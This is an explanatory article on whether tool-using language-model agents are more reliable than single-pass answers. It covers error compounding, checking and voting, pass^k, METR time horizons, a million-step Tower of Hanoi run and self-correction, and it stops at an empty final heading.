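# Whether tool-using language-model agents are more reliable than single-pass generation

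## What an agent adds to a single model answer, and what reliable means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using patterns it learned in training. In single-pass generation, the model reads a question and produces its answer in one go. It may reason at length first, but it receives no tool results and doesn't revise its answer afterward. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the loop ends. Most actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the model's context (the text the model reads at each step), runs the tool calls and determines when the loop ends. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including all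 its steps and results.

Companies now use agents for programming, research and customer service. People disagree about whether the extra steps make the results more reliable, because a step can introduce mistakes as well as expose them.

### One claim through both systems

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a pattern that many later agents follow, in which the model cycles through a written thought, an action and an observation. One test item was the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. In a single pass, PaLM-540B reasoned that the film was American and was made in 2010, so the claim was true. The date was wrong, but the model had no way to look it up. As an agent, the same model searched Wikipedia for the title, read that the film dates from 2007 and rejected the claim. *ReAct* also tested a version that could search but could not write out thoughts.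 It ran the same search and still accepted the claim. An agent can fail at using evidence as well as at finding it.

One of the demonstrations that the researchers wrote by hand for the model to imitate shows a longer run. The task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into. The first search returns the opening of an article, which does not mention the eastern sector. A lookup within the article gives "High Plains". A search for that name returns two different regions, so the next search specifies the one in the United States. The run ends with the answer that this region rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. If the task had been to find the difference between the two heights, a call to a calculator would have been one more turn of the same loop.

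### The loop, and where errors get in and out

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three assignments:

- action: aₜ = π(hₜ)
- observation: oₜ = E(aₜ)
- longer history: hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step t, which begins as the task description alone. The model supplies π, the rule that turns a history into an action. E is the environment the tools act on, and f appends the new action and its result to the history. If a false statement enters the history at step 3, it is part of the input from step 4 onward unless the scaffold removes it.

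An agent can catch errors at several points. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) puts a validation step between choosing an action and executing it, where the scaffold can reject a badly formed tool call or ask a person to confirm a payment. After execution, the observation may contradict something the model assumed. Before stopping, the model can run a test or check a source again. New errors can enter at much the same points. The model may send a poor query, misread a good result or stop too early, and the tool may return something irrelevant.

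*ReAct* gives an early measure of this tradeoff. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages, and sorted the failures by cause. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the single-pass failures and none of the agent's. But 47% of the agent's failures were reasoning errors, against 16% for the single pass, and in many of them the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Overall the agent did slightly worse, with 27.4% of answers correct against 29.4%. The experiments used PaLM-540B, an old model, and a deliberately crude search tool, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the same kinds of failure are still worth checking for.

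An agent can also reach a correct answer through faulty steps. Asked which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time, the agent instead found a district of Venice and a 2013 film with those names. It concluded that San Marco was older, which happened to be true of the games.

Some errors happen only because an agent acts. If a database request returns an error message even though the change went through, an agent that repeats the request without checking whether the change was made may issue a refund twice. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) lists this as one of seven failure modes. Its test set-up grades task success separately from what went wrong during the run, so a run can complete the task and still have failures along the way.

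### The two opposed claims

In a single pass, a model can use only its weights and the prompt. If neither contains the right date for an event, more thinking will not supply it. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves a version of this for groups of models. If they all see the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the right answer, because every message is computed from that evidence. The same reasoning applies to one model rereading its own draft. The proof assumes a reader that makes ideal use of its evidence, and a real model may well use its evidence better by thinking longer. But new evidence has to come from outside the model, and an agent can get it from tools. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls it crucial that agents obtain "ground truth" from their environment at each step.

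The argument against agents is that their errors compound. The model can get any action wrong, and later decisions rely on the result. If a run succeeds only when all its steps do, each added step lowers the chance of success, and even a small error rate per step makes failure likely over a long run. Kim and colleagues write that errors in extended interactions "cascade through execution chains", whereas on one-shot questions several independent answers can outvote a mistake. Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to recommend agents, also warns of higher costs and compounding errors.

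Each argument holds under a different assumption about what happens after a mistake. The first holds if a later observation exposes the mistake and the model acts on that observation, and the second holds if nothing exposes it. An agent's reliability therefore depends on how often a step repairs an existing error and how often it adds a new one. Both rates depend on the task and the kind of check available.

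### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right on average. Reliability, as engineers use the word for aircraft or reactors, is a broader property. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this concept to agents and divide it into four parts, which they measure with twelve metrics. A reliable agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, keeps working when someone rephrases the instruction or a tool fails, states confidence levels that show when it is likely to be wrong, and causes only limited damage when it fails.

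None of this follows from accuracy. Two agents can each complete 90% of their tasks but fail in different ways. If one always fails on refunds that involve two payment cards, its owner can send those cases to a person. If the other fails on a random tenth of everything, its owner has to check all of it or accept the losses. Accuracy also doesn't reflect severity, since a badly formatted reply and a deleted file each count as one failure. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen substantially.

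Two measures with similar names capture the first part, consistency. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer service, where one success in five attempts still leaves four customers without help. The table below compares two imaginary agents with the same accuracy.

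| | Average accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 59% in the first row is 0.9 to the fifth power. In the second row, repetition changes nothing because chance plays no part.

Researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds c times in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Researchers then average each estimate over all tasks. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%, and the estimate of pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%.

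On τ-bench's simulated retail tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded about 61% of the time on a single try, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight tries, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for the model, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that a 75% success rate gives a 42% chance of succeeding on all three trials. That calculation holds only if the rate is the same for every task.

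Tasks that agents never complete also need checking because, according to Anthropic, a success rate of zero over many trials is usually a sign of a broken task. In τ-bench's other domain, airline bookings, a later audit found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

### What makes a comparison fair

An experiment to measure what the agent loop contributes has to keep the model, the tasks and the technical set-up the same. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-equipped test environments, which is often more than the gap between leading models.

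The amount of computation is harder to control. An agent may call its model dozens of times, and extra calls can raise accuracy even without tools. The simplest way to use extra calls is majority voting, also called self-consistency: the model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its sampling, and the most frequent answer is chosen. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a large vote is nearly always right when the other 60% is spread over many different mistakes, but nearly always wrong when the model makes the same mistake every time.

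An agent should therefore have to beat a vote over several single-pass answers, as well as a single answer. In *ReAct*, the agent scored 60.9% on Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and a single pass scored 56.3%. A vote over 21 single-pass answers scored 60.4%, nearly matching the agent. On HotpotQA, the vote scored 33.4%, well ahead of the agent. The best results came from combining the two methods. On Fever, the score rose to 64.6% when Yao and colleagues took the vote first and used the agent only if fewer than half of the answers agreed.

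*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared three elaborate agent designs with a simple retry rule on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The elaborate designs debug their code, search over alternatives or reflect on their failures. The simple rule tries again with slightly more randomness, up to five times, if the code fails the example tests. The best elaborate design was not significantly more accurate than the simple rule, yet two of the designs cost over 50% more and the third cost over 50 times more. This suggests that testing and retrying alone could produce gains that might otherwise be credited to reflection. It is not evidence against outside checks, because the simple rule also ran tests. The problems were easy, and the paper leaves open whether reflection helps on harder ones.

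Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same weakness in published comparisons of multi-agent systems, in which several models exchange messages. In five studies that used both a single pass and sampled answers as baselines, the multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared against sampled answers, though most of those 53 leads were within the noise to begin with. The studies were not randomly selected, and most were sceptical audits. *PACE* sets out a more generally useful rule for comparing methods that use unequal resources. Showing that a complex system brings a gain requires giving the simple method at least as many resources, but a simple method that does as well with no more resources is enough to show that there is no gain.

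Two systems can rarely be compared on exactly equal resources, because thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time and tool calls cannot all match at once, and some are hard to count. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), one count of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning came to about 1,270 tokens when the requested budget was 10,000, so the paper matched the requested budgets instead.

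Voting is also not always a strong baseline. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of clinical prediction, voting used about ten times the tokens of a single answer and barely improved on it. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) compared its agent with a vote over repeated runs of the strongest competing method, using enough runs to match the agent's token use. Voting changed the competing method's scores by between −0.019 and +0.024, and the agent still scored higher on all four benchmarks. Repeated runs tended to fail in similar ways, so voting could correct few of the errors.

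In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, a majority vote over three runs of an agent added 0.5 points and used three times as many tokens as a single run. Using the reference answer to pick the best of the three runs would have added 4.5 points. A high pass@k is useful only to a user who can recognise the successful attempt.

Voting on each action within a run is a different procedure, and it can lower the success rate. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), success on one set of website tasks fell from 22.6% with one candidate action per step to 15.1% with a vote among twenty candidates, probably because different wordings of the same good action split the vote.

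Some tasks have no single-pass comparison, because a model that only writes text cannot do them. It cannot rebook a flight, for example. Kim and colleagues reserve the word "agentic" for tasks that require sustained interaction with an environment, gathering information piece by piece, and changing strategy in response to feedback. For these tasks, the sensible comparison is between an agent and a fixed pipeline, in which the programmer sets the steps in advance. Anthropic calls this a workflow and defines it by its "predefined code paths", whereas an agent directs its own process and use of tools. A program that always runs one search, pastes the results into the prompt and asks for an answer is a pipeline, and so is a majority vote. Pipelines are more predictable, and Anthropic advises developers to move to agents only for tasks whose steps they cannot foresee.

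Pipelines are also a useful comparison on questions that a single pass can answer. An agent with a search engine may beat a model without one only because it can search. Testing whether letting the model choose its own steps added anything requires comparing the agent with a pipeline that has the same search engine.

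## How errors add up over many steps, and how much checking is needed to stop them

The warning that an agent's errors compound rests on a short calculation. Suppose that a task takes n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that the outcome of one step has no effect on the next. Suppose also that a single mistake ruins the result. A run then succeeds with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

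At 99% accuracy per step, a run of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, a run of 100 steps about 37%, and a run of 500 steps less than 1%.

The same equation gives the longest task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives

H(s) = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use "horizon length" for the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of 69 steps at a 50% success rate, but only one step at a 99% success rate.

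### LeCun's argument and its two assumptions

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this law to argue against language models in March 2023. One of his slides for a debate at New York University was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it. If every token has some chance of taking the text away from all the right answers, and the text never returns to one, the chance of a right answer shrinks exponentially with length. The argument applies to single-pass generation as well as agents, since a long answer is also a chain of small steps.

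Sinha and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the calculation of how errors add up, both of which can be false: that accuracy per step is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself.

Accuracy is rarely constant, because some tasks are harder than others. If every run has a 2% error rate per step, 36% of runs get through 50 steps without an error. If half of the runs are instead on easy tasks, where the model never errs, and the other half have a 4% error rate, the average at the first step is still 2%, but 56% of runs get through. The simple law therefore underestimates how many long runs succeed when difficulty is uneven.

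Accuracy can also get worse as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, answering directly without reasoning. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models in this test, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs got longer. Part of the decline came from self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

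Tools are supposed to let an agent correct its mistakes, so the assumption that mistakes go uncorrected may not hold. How much the tools help depends on how many of the errors they catch.

### How many errors a check has to repair

Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, and that a check repairs a share c of the errors at once, before the next step begins. A step then leaves an error behind with probability e(1 − c), and a run of n steps succeeds with probability

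P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps, a 50-step run without checks succeeds 36% of the time. On a task of this length, a check is worth having even if it repairs only 80% of the errors, because it cuts the share of steps that leave an error behind to 0.4% and raises the success rate to 82%.

On a task of 1,000 steps, the same check is close to useless:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 50 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
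|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | about 2 in a billion |
| 80% | 82% | 2% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99.95% | 99% |

The last row comes from solving the equation for c. For a 99% chance of success over 1,000 steps, 1 − e(1 − c) must equal the thousandth root of 0.99, so only about one step in 100,000 can leave an uncorrected error. If e is 2%, the check can miss only one error in 2,000.

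Counting errors gives the same result with less algebra. A model that errs on 2% of 1,000 steps makes about 20 errors per run. For 99% of runs to end without an error, an average of about 0.01 errors per run can survive checking, so the check can miss only about one error in 2,000. If the model errs less often, the check can miss a proportionally larger share. A model that errs on one step in 1,000 averages one error per run, so a check that repairs 99% of errors is enough.

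The formula overstates the benefit of checking because it leaves out the errors that a check can introduce. Suppose a check repairs 80% of errors but also leads the model to replace a right result with a wrong one in 1% of correct steps. Over 50 steps, these new errors lower the success rate from 82% to 50%. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 in this example, so the agent would do better without the check if it spoiled more than about 1.6% of correct steps.

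The formula also assumes that repair is immediate. An agent that discovers a wrong date ten steps later has to find and redo any work that relied on it. In other ways the formula overestimates failure. Many real tasks can succeed despite a few mistakes, and some wrong steps, such as a search that returns nothing useful, only waste time.

### What a small gain per step is worth

The law also has an encouraging side. When a model is already accurate, a small improvement per step buys a large increase in the length of task it can complete:

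| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and so doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of short questions. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how the length of tasks that models can do may keep growing exponentially while scores on short tests appear to level off. A test of single questions can therefore understate the value of a better model to someone who runs it as an agent.

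Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model can complete in a single pass without tools. In this second version of the running-total task, the model received all the words at once, and they searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps when it answered directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers), managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

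These were the leading models of 2025. The task is easier than it looks, because a model can add the numbers in any order and in separate groups. Sinha and colleagues treat success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The steps of a real task differ in difficulty, and the agent usually has to work out what the steps are.

### From steps to hours

The steps in a real programming task are hard to count, so researchers have used time instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task takes a skilled person and how often an agent completes it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a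 few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people an estimated eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

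The horizons have grown quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, in the forum posts *tdko's Shortform*). About six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours at 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure. The interval is wide because too few of the tasks were hard enough to show the model's limits.

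METR published its latest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have time horizons of about one human working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new, longer tasks are estimates. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

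At 80% success, the horizon is much shorter, and it may be shorter still outside METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the research work that staff give to agents. The chart-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those internal horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes, so the chart-based estimates come to roughly nine and six hours. Naam extrapolated the chart-based estimates from a general index of model capability, which makes the exact ratios doubtful. A large gap is still plausible, because METR's main tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, whereas much office work has neither property.

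### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with task length. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life. An agent with a half-life T would complete a task of length t with probability

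P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the pⁿ law with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 71% of half-hour tasks. One reason to expect this pattern is that longer tasks usually contain more steps, and an error at any step can end the attempt.

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but METR's fitted curve gives 25 minutes, so GPT-5 did worse on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. This is only a rough test, because both horizons come from the fitted curve, and its shape affects their ratio.

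A fuller analysis by Gus Hamilton changed Ord's mind, as Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients last. In that model,

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

where λ sets the overall time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes. When k is 1, the rate is constant and the model reduces to Ord's. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. For the people who attempted the same tasks, k was about 0.37. The next table compares three cases that all have the same 50% horizon.

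| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success at four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | about 1/1,200 | about 1/93,000 |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate therefore makes success more likely on very long tasks but makes near-certainty harder to reach on short ones. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant failure rate, but about two minutes with a falling one (k = 0.6).

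The data don't establish that agents get better as they work, because they compare success on short tasks with success on long ones and don't show when in a run the errors occurred. Differences in difficulty between runs can produce the same pattern without any improvement. In the earlier example, half of the runs had an error rate of zero and half had 4%, so most of the runs still free of errors after 50 steps are the easy ones. The average error rate among these remaining runs is about 0.5%, down from 2% for all runs at the start, though no single run became more accurate.

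METR's results suggest that difficulty varies a great deal even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A constant chance of failure per minute would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined how the difficulty of a task for an AI relates to the time it takes a human, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk of failure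 per minute, under which a 30-minute task would carry 15 times the exposure of a 2-minute task. Human time is a useful measure of difficulty, but it is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

Estimates are very uncertain at high success rates, which matter most for reliability. METR's logistic curve fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull curve, yet Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, at one-twentieth of the length METR's curve gives. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A chart of an agent's 50% horizon is therefore not a sound basis for estimating its 99% horizon.

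### A million steps without an error

The arithmetic of error repair suggests that very long tasks are possible if the check is good enough and comes early enough. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading reasoning models had mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, and then failed almost completely as disks were added.

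Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold passed only that move and position to the next call, so no prompt included a long history or any discussion of earlier moves.

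For every move, the scaffold collected several independent answers and counted identical ones as votes. It stopped when one answer was k votes ahead of every other. The chance that this procedure picks the wrong answer is easy to work out when there are just two candidates, the right answer with probability p and one wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If the wrong answer received r votes, the right answer received r + k, and the sequence has probability pʳ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʳ. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins, and the probability is pʳ(1 − p)ʳ⁺ᵏ. Whatever r is, the first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and the chance of error is

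P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

If p is 99%, each additional vote of required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely. Over the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Required lead k | Chance of error per move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
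| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of three votes leaves slightly more than one expected error in the whole run, so only about one run in three would be perfect. Reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so raising the lead to four increases the number of calls per move only from about 3.1 to 4.1. In the repair formula, a lead of three removes 99.99% of the errors and a lead of four removes 99.9999%.

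Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three votes, because GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99% accurate on a single move. Its short answers were wrong about once in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run, and their run did solve the puzzle with no errors. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of voting, although one move took 18 rounds.

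The method depends on small steps. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy each, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the scaffold would have to sample an enormous number of answers before the correct one led by three votes. Meyerson and colleagues show that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, it grows only slightly faster than the total number of moves, because the required lead increases with the logarithm of the task's length. This helps explain why Sinha and colleagues gained little from voting on finished answers in their running-total task. Each finished answer may contain a different mistake, and few may be entirely correct.

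The scaffold also discarded answers that had the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens before counting votes. The usual practice is to repair badly formatted answers, but Meyerson and colleagues noticed that bad formatting often accompanied confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The filter mainly helped by reducing correlated errors. Without it, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and the filter removed much of this excess.

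### What the million-step result depended on

Every prompt included the strategy, so the model did not have to find a plan, and the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step. By the definitions used here, the system is more a pipeline than an agent, and it used no outside tools to check the moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to study whether a model can carry out a known procedure without errors. They leave the discovery of procedures mostly to later work, but report promising early trials on multiplying large numbers.

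Every step also had one right answer in one exact form, which made the votes easy to count. Agents on websites lack that advantage, which probably explains why voting on each action backfired in the web experiment described earlier. A separate model could group answers that differ only in wording, but it would add mistakes of its own.

Each call needed only the current position of the disks, but many long tasks also depend on what happened in earlier steps. METR's example of a task that takes many hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent on such a task has to work from its history, including any errors in it.

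Most importantly, the errors rarely coincided. GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both of two separate trials on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. But suppose that on one move out of the million, the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Requiring a three-vote lead would then select the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a four-vote lead would raise this to 84%. More votes make the error more likely, and one such move is enough to spoil the run. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using a variety of models, which helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

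## When a model reviews its own answer without new evidence

The simplest addition to single-pass generation is to prompt the model again to check and revise its answer. The model runs no search, executes no code and receives no outside comments. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. The second pass may catch a mistake, just as a person who adds up a column of figures twice may get it right the second time, but it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

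### The condition for a helpful revision

Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly at first. Let c be the chance that a review corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. After the review, accuracy is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c, so the change is

gain = (1 − a)c − ab

Review improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ab, where a is the model's initial accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that review corrects, and b is the share of its right answers that review spoils. Suppose c is 30% and b is 5%. A model that starts at 80% accuracy gains 6 points from corrections and loses 4 to spoiled answers, a net gain of 2. A model that starts at 90% gains 3 points and loses 4.5, a net loss of 1.5, even though c and b are the same.

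The gain is zero when a equals c/(b + c), which is 86% in this example. If b and c stayed the same in every round, repeated reviews would pull accuracy toward 86% from either side, and a model that started at 95% would get worse each time. The condition can also be written as c/b > a/(1 − a), which gives the following requirements:

| Accuracy of the first answer | How many times larger than b must c be? |
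|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 80% | more than 4 |
| 90% | more than 9 |
| 95% | more than 19 |
| 99% | more than 99 |

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) derives the same condition and measures both rates in models with downloadable weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers but made only 5% of its right ones wrong. Yet the small model gained 25.5 points and the large one lost 1.1, because the small model started at 17% and the large one at 89%. A score of 17% on grade-school maths also suggests a poor first attempt, which a better first prompt might have fixed without any review.

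### The 2023 result

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to how the papers had measured them. Huang and Chen's team tested models on three sets of questions where earlier work had found improvements: GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and 100 HotpotQA questions, this time without access to Wikipedia. Each model answered, wrote a criticism of its answer and then answered again with the criticism in its context, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

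| Model | Questions | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Stopping when the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

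The last column uses the method of the earlier papers. After each round, the experimenters compared the answer with the answer key and stopped if it was right. This sets b to zero, because the model never gets a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, so the score cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing would raise the score. The method also has no practical use, because anyone who has the answer key doesn't need the model's answer.

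The wording of the review prompt partly explains GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues prompted the model to find problems with its answer, and the wrong options in that test often sound relevant. They also tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo. The best of these lowered its GSM8K score from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem in a sample of 200. For a strong model given neutral prompts, the results are better evidence that review did not help than that it did serious harm.

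Another of the earlier gains came from an incomplete first prompt. The task was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly say that all of them were required. The model learned this only at the review stage. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 82% of the concepts on its first attempt and 75% after reviewing its answer.

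Review also did worse than voting when both used the same number of model calls. One round of review takes three calls. On GSM8K, a vote over three separate answers raised the accuracy of a slightly older version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%, while a round of review did not improve the newer version's accuracy. Huang and colleagues also had three copies of the older version criticise one another's answers. This debate reached 83.0% with nine responses in total, while a vote over nine answers reached 88.2%.

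### "Are you sure?"

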